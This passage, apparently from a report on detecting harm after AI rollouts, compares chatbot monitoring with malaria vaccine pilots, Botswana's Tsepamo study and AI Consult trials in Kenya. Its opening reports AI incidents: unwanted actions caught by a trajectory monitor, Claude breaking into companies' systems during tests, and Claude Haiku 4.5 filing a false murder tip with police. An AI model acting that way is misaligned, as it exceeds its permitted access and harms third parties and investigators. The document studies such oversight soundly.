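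OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless on its own. The monitor can stop the model and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

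This is good evidence that a developer can detect failures without waiting for outsiders to complain. But the users were employees who knew what they had asked the model to do, and the unwanted actions, unlike a wrong answer that a family believes, left traces in computer records. The pause also could not undo everything. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results the model had published, but other people had already seen them and used the method in their own work.

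### Records that nobody had searched

Records help only if someone looks at them. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three companies during security tests. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reported that two of the companies had not noticed. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

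Anthropic found these three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its tests. The search missed a separate batch, which the company found in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. SecurityWeek reported that this batch contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic had therefore held the record of a serious incident for about seven months without noticing it. The company later searched 481 million transcripts, so a developer can search at that scale once it knows what to look for.

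In October, Anthropic reported less serious cases. In one, it had asked the model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders, saying it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam and not forwarded to detectives, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

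The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the model submitted it. Anthropic may have spent part of that time investigating. Philadelphia has a free press, working courts and a police force that can reach an AI company, but none of these could help while nobody there knew that anything had happened. The spam filter protected detectives from a false lead but also removed the only chance that one of them would ask where the tip came from.

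The false tip came from the company's own testing and did little damage. A more convincing tip might have reached a detective and prompted a complaint sooner. It might also have led the detective to investigate an innocent person, with no sign that an AI model had written the tip.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. It does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police confirmed their case in a public statement, but a small clinic in an early market might not have the staff to search its records or publish what it found. The public would then depend entirely on the developer's account.

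## Active monitoring built into a rollout

Conversation records do not show what happened to a user afterwards, so somebody has to question or examine people whether or not they complain. Researchers in several African countries have done this for a vaccine, an HIV drug and an AI system used in clinics.

### The malaria vaccine pilots

RTS,S, the first licensed malaria vaccine, worked in a large African trial, but *Safety profile of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine in infants and children* describes three safety concerns from that trial. Among children who started the course at 5 to 17 months, 21 in the two vaccinated groups developed meningitis, compared with one in the control group, which was half their combined size. Cerebral malaria, which affects the brain, was about twice as common among the vaccinated (43 cases against 10, again in twice as many children). Vaccinated girls were also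 more likely to die than girls in the control group (2.4% against 1.3%).

Complaints would have been a poor way to settle these questions. The cases did not cluster in the days after an injection, so parents and nurses had little reason to blame the vaccine.

Ghana, Kenya and Malawi introduced the malaria vaccine RTS,S in 2019 in a way that could answer those questions. *Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* (Asante, Mathanga and colleagues, 2024) reports that the health authorities divided the pilot regions into 158 areas of about 100,000 people each and randomly chose which would get the vaccine first. The researchers trained staff at 18 hospitals to diagnose meningitis and severe malaria by the same definitions, and gave them kits for taking spinal fluid. According to CIDRAP's *RTS,S malaria vaccine averted 1 in 8 deaths among eligible kids*, 26,000 local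 people reported children's deaths outside the hospitals. An interviewer then visited each family to ask about the child's illness.

Even this system missed cases. Doctors took spinal fluid from only 62% of children with suspected meningitis, and the researchers think some deaths went unreported. They dealt with this by also counting cases among children who were too old or too young for the vaccine. Let *E* be the number of cases among children of the right age and *N* the number among the others, with 1 for the vaccine areas and 2 for the comparison areas. The researchers calculated

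(*E*₁/*N*₁) ÷ (*E*₂/*N*₂)

If hospitals in the vaccine areas record only half of cases, *E*₁ and *N*₁ both halve and the result stays the same. But the method fails if staff in the vaccine areas look harder for illness in children of vaccine age than in other children. For deaths, the counts were 2,386 and 4,419 in the vaccine areas and 2,362 and 4,031 in the comparison areas, which gives 0.92.

By April 2021, 652,673 children had received at least one dose. A ratio of 1 in the table means the vaccine made no difference.

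| Safety question | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0.63 | 0.22–1.79 |
| Cerebral malaria | 1.03 | 0.61–1.74 |
| Effect on deaths, girls compared with boys | 1.03 | 0.88–1.21 |

The meningitis result is reassuring despite its wide interval. The trial had suggested a tenfold risk, which would have pushed the ratio to about 5.5 even if only half the eligible children had been vaccinated. The result for cerebral malaria is weaker, because a doubled risk would have given a ratio of only about 1.5, which is within the interval. Asante and colleagues also say they could not exclude a doubled risk.

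Two other results suggest that the monitoring could have detected harm. Hospital admissions for illnesses that the vaccine should not affect were almost equal in the two sets of areas, with a ratio of 1.04. Admissions for severe malaria fell by 32%, about as much as expected from the trial. If the hospitals had recorded cases too poorly to reveal a difference, they would probably have missed this benefit too.

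The researchers had also agreed in advance that WHO could recommend the vaccine more broadly if the three safety problems did not recur and the data on severe malaria and deaths were consistent with a benefit. WHO recommended wider use in October 2021 without waiting for the final mortality results, which came in 2026 and showed 13.2% fewer deaths among eligible children.

CIDRAP reports 6,152 deaths in the comparison areas among children old enough for the third dose. If vaccination there had reduced those deaths by 13.2%, about 800 of the children would have lived. Nobody knew the vaccine would have this effect when the pilots began, and Asante and colleagues expected supplies to fall far short of demand for years even after the recommendation. A developer who delays a useful product in some regions should still take into account the benefits people there miss.

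### Botswana's false alarm

In Botswana, the Tsepamo study's active surveillance found a signal early. *Neural tube defects by antiretroviral and HIV exposure in the Tsepamo Study* (Zash, Holmes and colleagues, 2019) reports that the study began in 2014 at eight government hospitals and expanded to 18. Midwives examine every baby, including stillbirths. If the mother agrees, research assistants photograph any major abnormality for an expert who does not know which drugs she took. *Update on neural tube defects with antiretroviral exposure in the Tsepamo Study* (Zash, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports that the study covered about 70% of all births in the country by 2022.

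In May 2018 the researchers reported a possible danger from dolutegravir, an HIV drug. Of 426 babies whose mothers were taking it when they conceived, four had neural tube defects, malformations of the brain or spine such as spina bifida. *Southern African HIV Clinicians Society Guidance on the use of dolutegravir* (Moorhouse, Carmona and colleagues, 2018) gives the figure for women on other HIV drugs as 14 of 11,173 babies. At that rate, 426 babies would include 0.5 cases on average, and the chance of four or more would be about 0.2%.

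The researchers kept counting:

| Data up to | Births after dolutegravir at conception | Neural tube defects | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | 426 | 4 | 0.94% |
| March 2019 | 1,683 | 5 | 0.30% |
| April 2020 | 3,591 | 7 | 0.19% |
| March 2022 | 9,460 | 10 | 0.11% |

The later births are better evidence than the running total, which includes the four cases that first raised concern. Among the 9,034 births after the first report, six babies had a defect (0.07%), below the 0.13% originally found with other drugs. The first cluster was probably a coincidence, since researchers who compare several drugs and many kinds of birth defect will eventually find a cluster by chance.

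The alarm had drawbacks while it lasted. *Birth outcomes following antiretroviral exposure during pregnancy*, a South African study, noted that it was already delaying use of an effective treatment in women who might become pregnant. *AntiRetroviral Therapy In Second-line*, the plan for a later trial of dolutegravir, required such women to use contraception. *Use of dolutegravir in women of childbearing potential* (Haidari, Farrugia and colleagues, 2018) described how a London HIV clinic identified 115 women on the drug, reviewed their notes and put an alert on their records.

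It was still right to report the signal, since a true risk of 1 in 100 would have harmed many children, but it would have been a mistake to treat 0.94% as a good estimate of the risk. The midwives examined every baby, so publicity could not greatly inflate the later counts the way it can inflate voluntary reports, and the later data could correct the early estimate.

Researchers had few other sources to check the result against. *Current perspectives on paediatric HIV management* reports that an international pregnancy registry had only 248 births after exposure to dolutegravir at conception, with one defect, and that 7% of its data came from Africa. Clinics in London therefore acted on evidence from Botswana's hospitals. A middle-income country can be a good early market for detecting harm if someone pays to examine everyone.

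### An AI adviser in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training plus an internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. A green mark means no concern, a yellow mark comes with advice, and a red mark opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge. The officer makes the final decision.

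Penda first tested a simpler version in 2024. Its own quality team checked 100 randomly chosen cases and found no harmful advice. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) reported in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* that a panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 records from the same year and judged the advice actively harmful in 115 of them (7.8%). In 67 of those cases, the harmful advice appeared in the final notes. If the true rate was 7.8%, the chance of finding no harmful advice in Penda's sample was about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers therefore probably used different standards, and a developer that audits itself could easily adopt the more lenient one.

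In early 2025 Penda gave an improved version of the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a total of 39,849 visits, although its two comparison groups add up to 39,579. The tool also ran silently for the other half, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

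A group of 108 physicians reviewed the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits for errors, without knowing who had used the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 94.5% of the responses they rated, but they rated only one response in eight.

The evidence about patients was thinner. Penda's routine phone calls eight days after a visit reached only 38.5% of patients. Among those reached, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For serious harm, the study relied on 12 safety reports from staff, two of which involved deaths. Reviewers concluded that the tool's advice had not caused harm in any of these cases. One of the patients who died was a baby in the AI group who had low oxygen levels. The tool had issued several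 red warnings, but at that stage clinicians could not reliably see them.

Korom and colleagues also found that patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely than others to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%). Some patients probably wanted an antibiotic they did not need and left satisfied when they got one. A clinic that judged its treatment by how many patients came back to complain would have mistaken inappropriate prescribing for better care.

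### When the researchers called everyone

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, put much more effort into finding out what happened to patients. It ran from April to July 2025, enrolled 9,691 patients and again randomised the clinicians. Research assistants called each patient 3 and 14 days after the visit, and tried again every day if nobody answered. They lost contact with only 90 patients, about 1%. But the trial had excluded anyone unwilling or unable to take follow-up calls, so we can learn little from it about people without a phone.

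Treatment failed in 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the control group. Failures included return visits for unresolved symptoms, a need for emergency care, and serious errors such as missed diagnoses. After adjustment for the groups' different mixes of clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit, but it makes a large increase in treatment failures unlikely.

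The researchers found 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. At the same death rate, about 24 patients would have died after the 39,579 visits in the earlier study, where staff reported two deaths. That suggests staff reported about 8% of deaths, even at a well-run clinic chain that had had a reporting system since 2020. The estimate is very rough because six deaths is a small number and the researchers counted deaths from any cause in the trial, while staff in the earlier study may have reported only those they thought were related to care.

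The benefit seen in the trial also depended on who judged the outcome. Reviewers rated the notes of clinicians with AI as clearly better, but patients did not recover noticeably more often. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which can make care look better to reviewers than it was.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this directly at two clinics in Kano, the Nigerian city where Pfizer had tested Trovan. Health workers wrote a treatment plan, received advice from an AI model, and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the treatment, so bad AI advice could not harm the patient. Academic physicians who only read the notes preferred the revised plans. The physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement, and laboratory tests did not show that the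 AI had helped health workers find more cases of malaria, anaemia or urinary infection. A developer that checks its chatbot only by reading conversations also lacks the information that physicians get from examining patients.

### What each programme paid for

Unlike complaints, these programmes provided a known number of people exposed, a comparison group, a search for harm that did not depend on people reporting it, and someone with the power to stop the rollout.

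| Programme | People exposed | Comparison group | Search for harm | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria vaccine pilots | Children of vaccine age in 79 areas | 79 areas chosen at random to start later | Hospital tests and reports of all child deaths | Health authorities, with advice from WHO and an independent safety board |
| Tsepamo | Mothers on dolutegravir at conception | Mothers on other drugs, not randomised | Midwives examined every baby | Regulators and the groups that write treatment guidelines |
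| AI Consult, first study | 20,589 visits | 18,990 visits to randomly chosen clinicians | Review of sampled notes; calls reached 38.5% | Penda |
| AI Consult, trial | 4,693 patients | 4,654 patients of randomly chosen clinicians | Calls to everyone; about 1% lost | Penda, advised by an independent safety board |

The power to stop a rollout is the easiest of these to neglect, because it produces no data. In the AI Consult trial, the researchers had to report every serious event to the safety board within 48 hours. The board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend a suspension. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided the tool was outside its remit. When a trial like this ends, the board's role ends too, and the company that runs the clinics decides whether to continue.

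### A follow-up study for a chatbot

A chatbot developer could use the same methods. Suppose again that a new feature harms 1 in 20,000 users. A developer that follows 60,000 users and finds every case has a 95% chance of seeing at least one, by the Poisson formula used earlier. It would need 6 million users to get the same chance from complaints at a capture rate of 1%.

In practice, follow-up is incomplete, so the number of users to enrol depends on the share of *harmed* users whom the interviewers reach and on how often the interviewers recognise the harm.

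| Harmed users reached | Harm recognised when reached | Users to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 60,000 |
| 80% | 100% | 75,000 |
| 80% | 80% | 94,000 |
| 50% | 80% | 150,000 |

The last row shows how an average contact rate can mislead. Interviewers might reach 80% of all users but only 50% of the harmed ones, because people who are in hospital or in debt are harder to reach by phone. The developer can test for this by trying harder to trace a random sample of the missing users.

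Finding a case also does not show that the chatbot caused it. In the earlier example, 200 in a million users would have suffered the same kind of harm without the feature. Among 60,000 users, that is 12 cases, in addition to the three that the feature caused. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 250 and 200 cases per million at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 1.4 million users with the feature and as many without it.

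One solution is to read the conversations of people who report harm, with their permission. If a child received too much medicine, a local pharmacist can check whether the chatbot recommended that dose. This works less well for a suicide or a failed business, where the chatbot may have been one influence among many.

The developer can also follow the users most at risk. Suppose that 5% of users ask about medicines and that all the harm caused by the feature falls on them. Their risk is then 1 in 1,000, and the developer needs to follow only 3,000 of them, or 3,750 if it can reach only 80% of them, to have a 95% chance of seeing a case. A statistical comparison also becomes feasible. It would need about 11,000 users per group if coincidental cases are spread evenly over all users, and about 71,000 if those cases, like the harm, occur only among people who ask about medicines. The number needed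 is probably in between, because sick people are more likely to ask about medicines.

Two ten-minute calls to each of 75,000 users would take 25,000 hours, or about 48 interviewers working full time for three months, even if everyone answered the first time. Two or three interviewers could call 3,750 users in the same period. AI Consult's model cost about four cents per patient, so careful follow-up can easily cost more than running the AI. A targeted study requires fewer calls, but it finds only the harms the developer expected, so some of the budget should go to a random sample of all users.

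### Measuring the complaint channel

Complaints are still worth collecting, since any user can make one and they may reveal harms that no interviewer thought to ask about. The developer needs to know how many of them reach it.

The developer can test part of the channel by planting reports with known answers, much as Global Witness submitted test advertisements to Facebook. Suppose speakers of the local language send 100 realistic reports of harm through the app, and 60 reach the safety team with their meaning intact. The success rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The reviewers should not know which reports are tests, and the developer must remove the tests from its statistics. It should not plant reports with the police or a public hotline unless they agree.

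Planted reports measure only what happens after someone complains. To find out how many people complain, the developer can survey a random sample of users in their own language. A harm that affects 1 in 20,000 is too rare for a survey to measure, so the survey has to ask about more common problems, such as following advice that turned out to be wrong. If 100 respondents had such a problem and five reported it, the reporting rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 11%. Multiplying 5% by the 60% from the planted reports gives a capture rate of 3%.

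The true rate for serious harm may be higher, because people have more reason to complain about an injury than about wasted time. It may also be lower, because survey respondents cannot report a harm they did not notice or did not connect with the chatbot. A cautious developer would use the bottom of the range, about 1%.

The people who run these tests should not depend on a successful launch for their pay or promotion. The gap between Penda's audit and the physicians' review is a good reason to hire a local university or research institute to run them.

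### A rule for when silence counts

With these measurements, a developer can decide in advance when a lack of reported harm is good enough evidence to expand. One possible rule is:

1. Before the launch, name the harms that would stop the expansion, and set the highest acceptable rate for each, *p*\*.
2. For each main language group, estimate the capture rate, *q*, and use the low end of the range.
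3. Count only the users, *N*, who have had the product long enough for harm to develop and a report to arrive.
4. Let silence count in favour of expansion only if *N* × *p*\* × *q* is at least 3. If the developer uses both complaints and follow-up, add the results.
5. If the total is below 3, follow more users or wait.
6. Give someone outside the product team the power to pause the rollout.

"Silence" here means no case in which reviewers think the product may have caused the harm. It would be suspicious if no cases were reported at all, because some coincidental ones should still appear.

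In the earlier example, 900,000 users spoke the main language and 100,000 spoke a low-resource language. The table applies the rule to both groups, using a highest acceptable rate of 1 in 20,000 and a 1% capture rate for complaints.

| Group | Complaints only | Complaints plus 75,000 users followed, 80% reached |
|---|---|---|
| Main language | 0.45: silence does not count | 3.45: silence counts |
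| Low-resource language | 0.05: silence does not count | 3.05: silence counts |

The developer would have to enrol three-quarters of all users in the smaller group. If that is unrealistic, it could settle for ruling out a harm rate above 1 in 2,000, which requires 7,500 users at 80% follow-up. The rule does not set an acceptable rate, but it stops the developer from using a clean record in the main language as evidence about everyone else.

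The developer also needs a plan for when a case appears. Tsepamo's experience suggests pausing new sign-ups in the affected group, investigating the first cases, and then using a fresh set of users to estimate the risk. For a severe harm with an obvious cause, such as a chatbot that gives lethal doses, the developer should withdraw the feature without waiting for more cases.

The malaria vaccine pilots are a precedent for setting the conditions for expansion in advance, but WHO had less to gain from expansion than a company would. A developer could weaken the conditions when they became inconvenient. Publishing them before the launch would at least make the change visible.

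### Consent and privacy

Following people means collecting sensitive information about them. In the first AI Consult study, 78% of eligible visits involved patients who had agreed to Penda's general consent form. An ethics committee decided that the study needed no further consent because it used routine data without names or other identifiers. In the later trial, patients gave written consent and learned that their clinician might use AI. Only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients declined.

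Chatbot users may be less willing to take follow-up calls. They have no relationship with a local clinic, and many have told the chatbot things they have told nobody else. A call about a conversation on domestic violence could put a user in danger if an abusive partner answers the phone. The developer should ask users in advance whether and how it may contact them, and interviewers should not mention the topic until they know who is listening. Paying users for their time is reasonable, but a large payment could undermine consent, as in the Worldcoin case.

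People who refuse may also face different risks from those who agree. The developer can compare the two groups on basic facts such as language and hours of use, but it cannot learn whether people who refused were harmed without ignoring their refusal. It should count them as not followed up when it applies the rule.

### Rare, slow and indirect harms

Follow-up becomes impractical when a harm is very rare. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one user in a million, a developer would need to follow 3 million people. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend their trial. For very rare harms, complaints and automated searches of conversations remain the main tools, but neither can rule out a harm before the rollout expands.

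Detecting slow harms depends more on how long people are followed than on how many are followed. The AI Consult trial stopped following patients after 14 days, so it could not show whether clinicians who rely on the tool gradually lose their own skills. The vaccine pilots lasted 46 months, and their comparison areas went without the vaccine for most of that time. Few technology companies would wait so long, and people in the comparison areas could use another company's chatbot. A developer can expand sooner and keep following the first users, but it loses its comparison group once everyone has the product.

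Following users also misses harm to other people, such as someone who loses money to a scam written with a chatbot. The vaccine pilots counted deaths among all children in an area, vaccinated or not. A developer could introduce a feature in randomly chosen districts and compare the fraud reported to banks and the police there with the fraud reported in other districts. This would require many districts and a feature that people in the other districts could not easily use.
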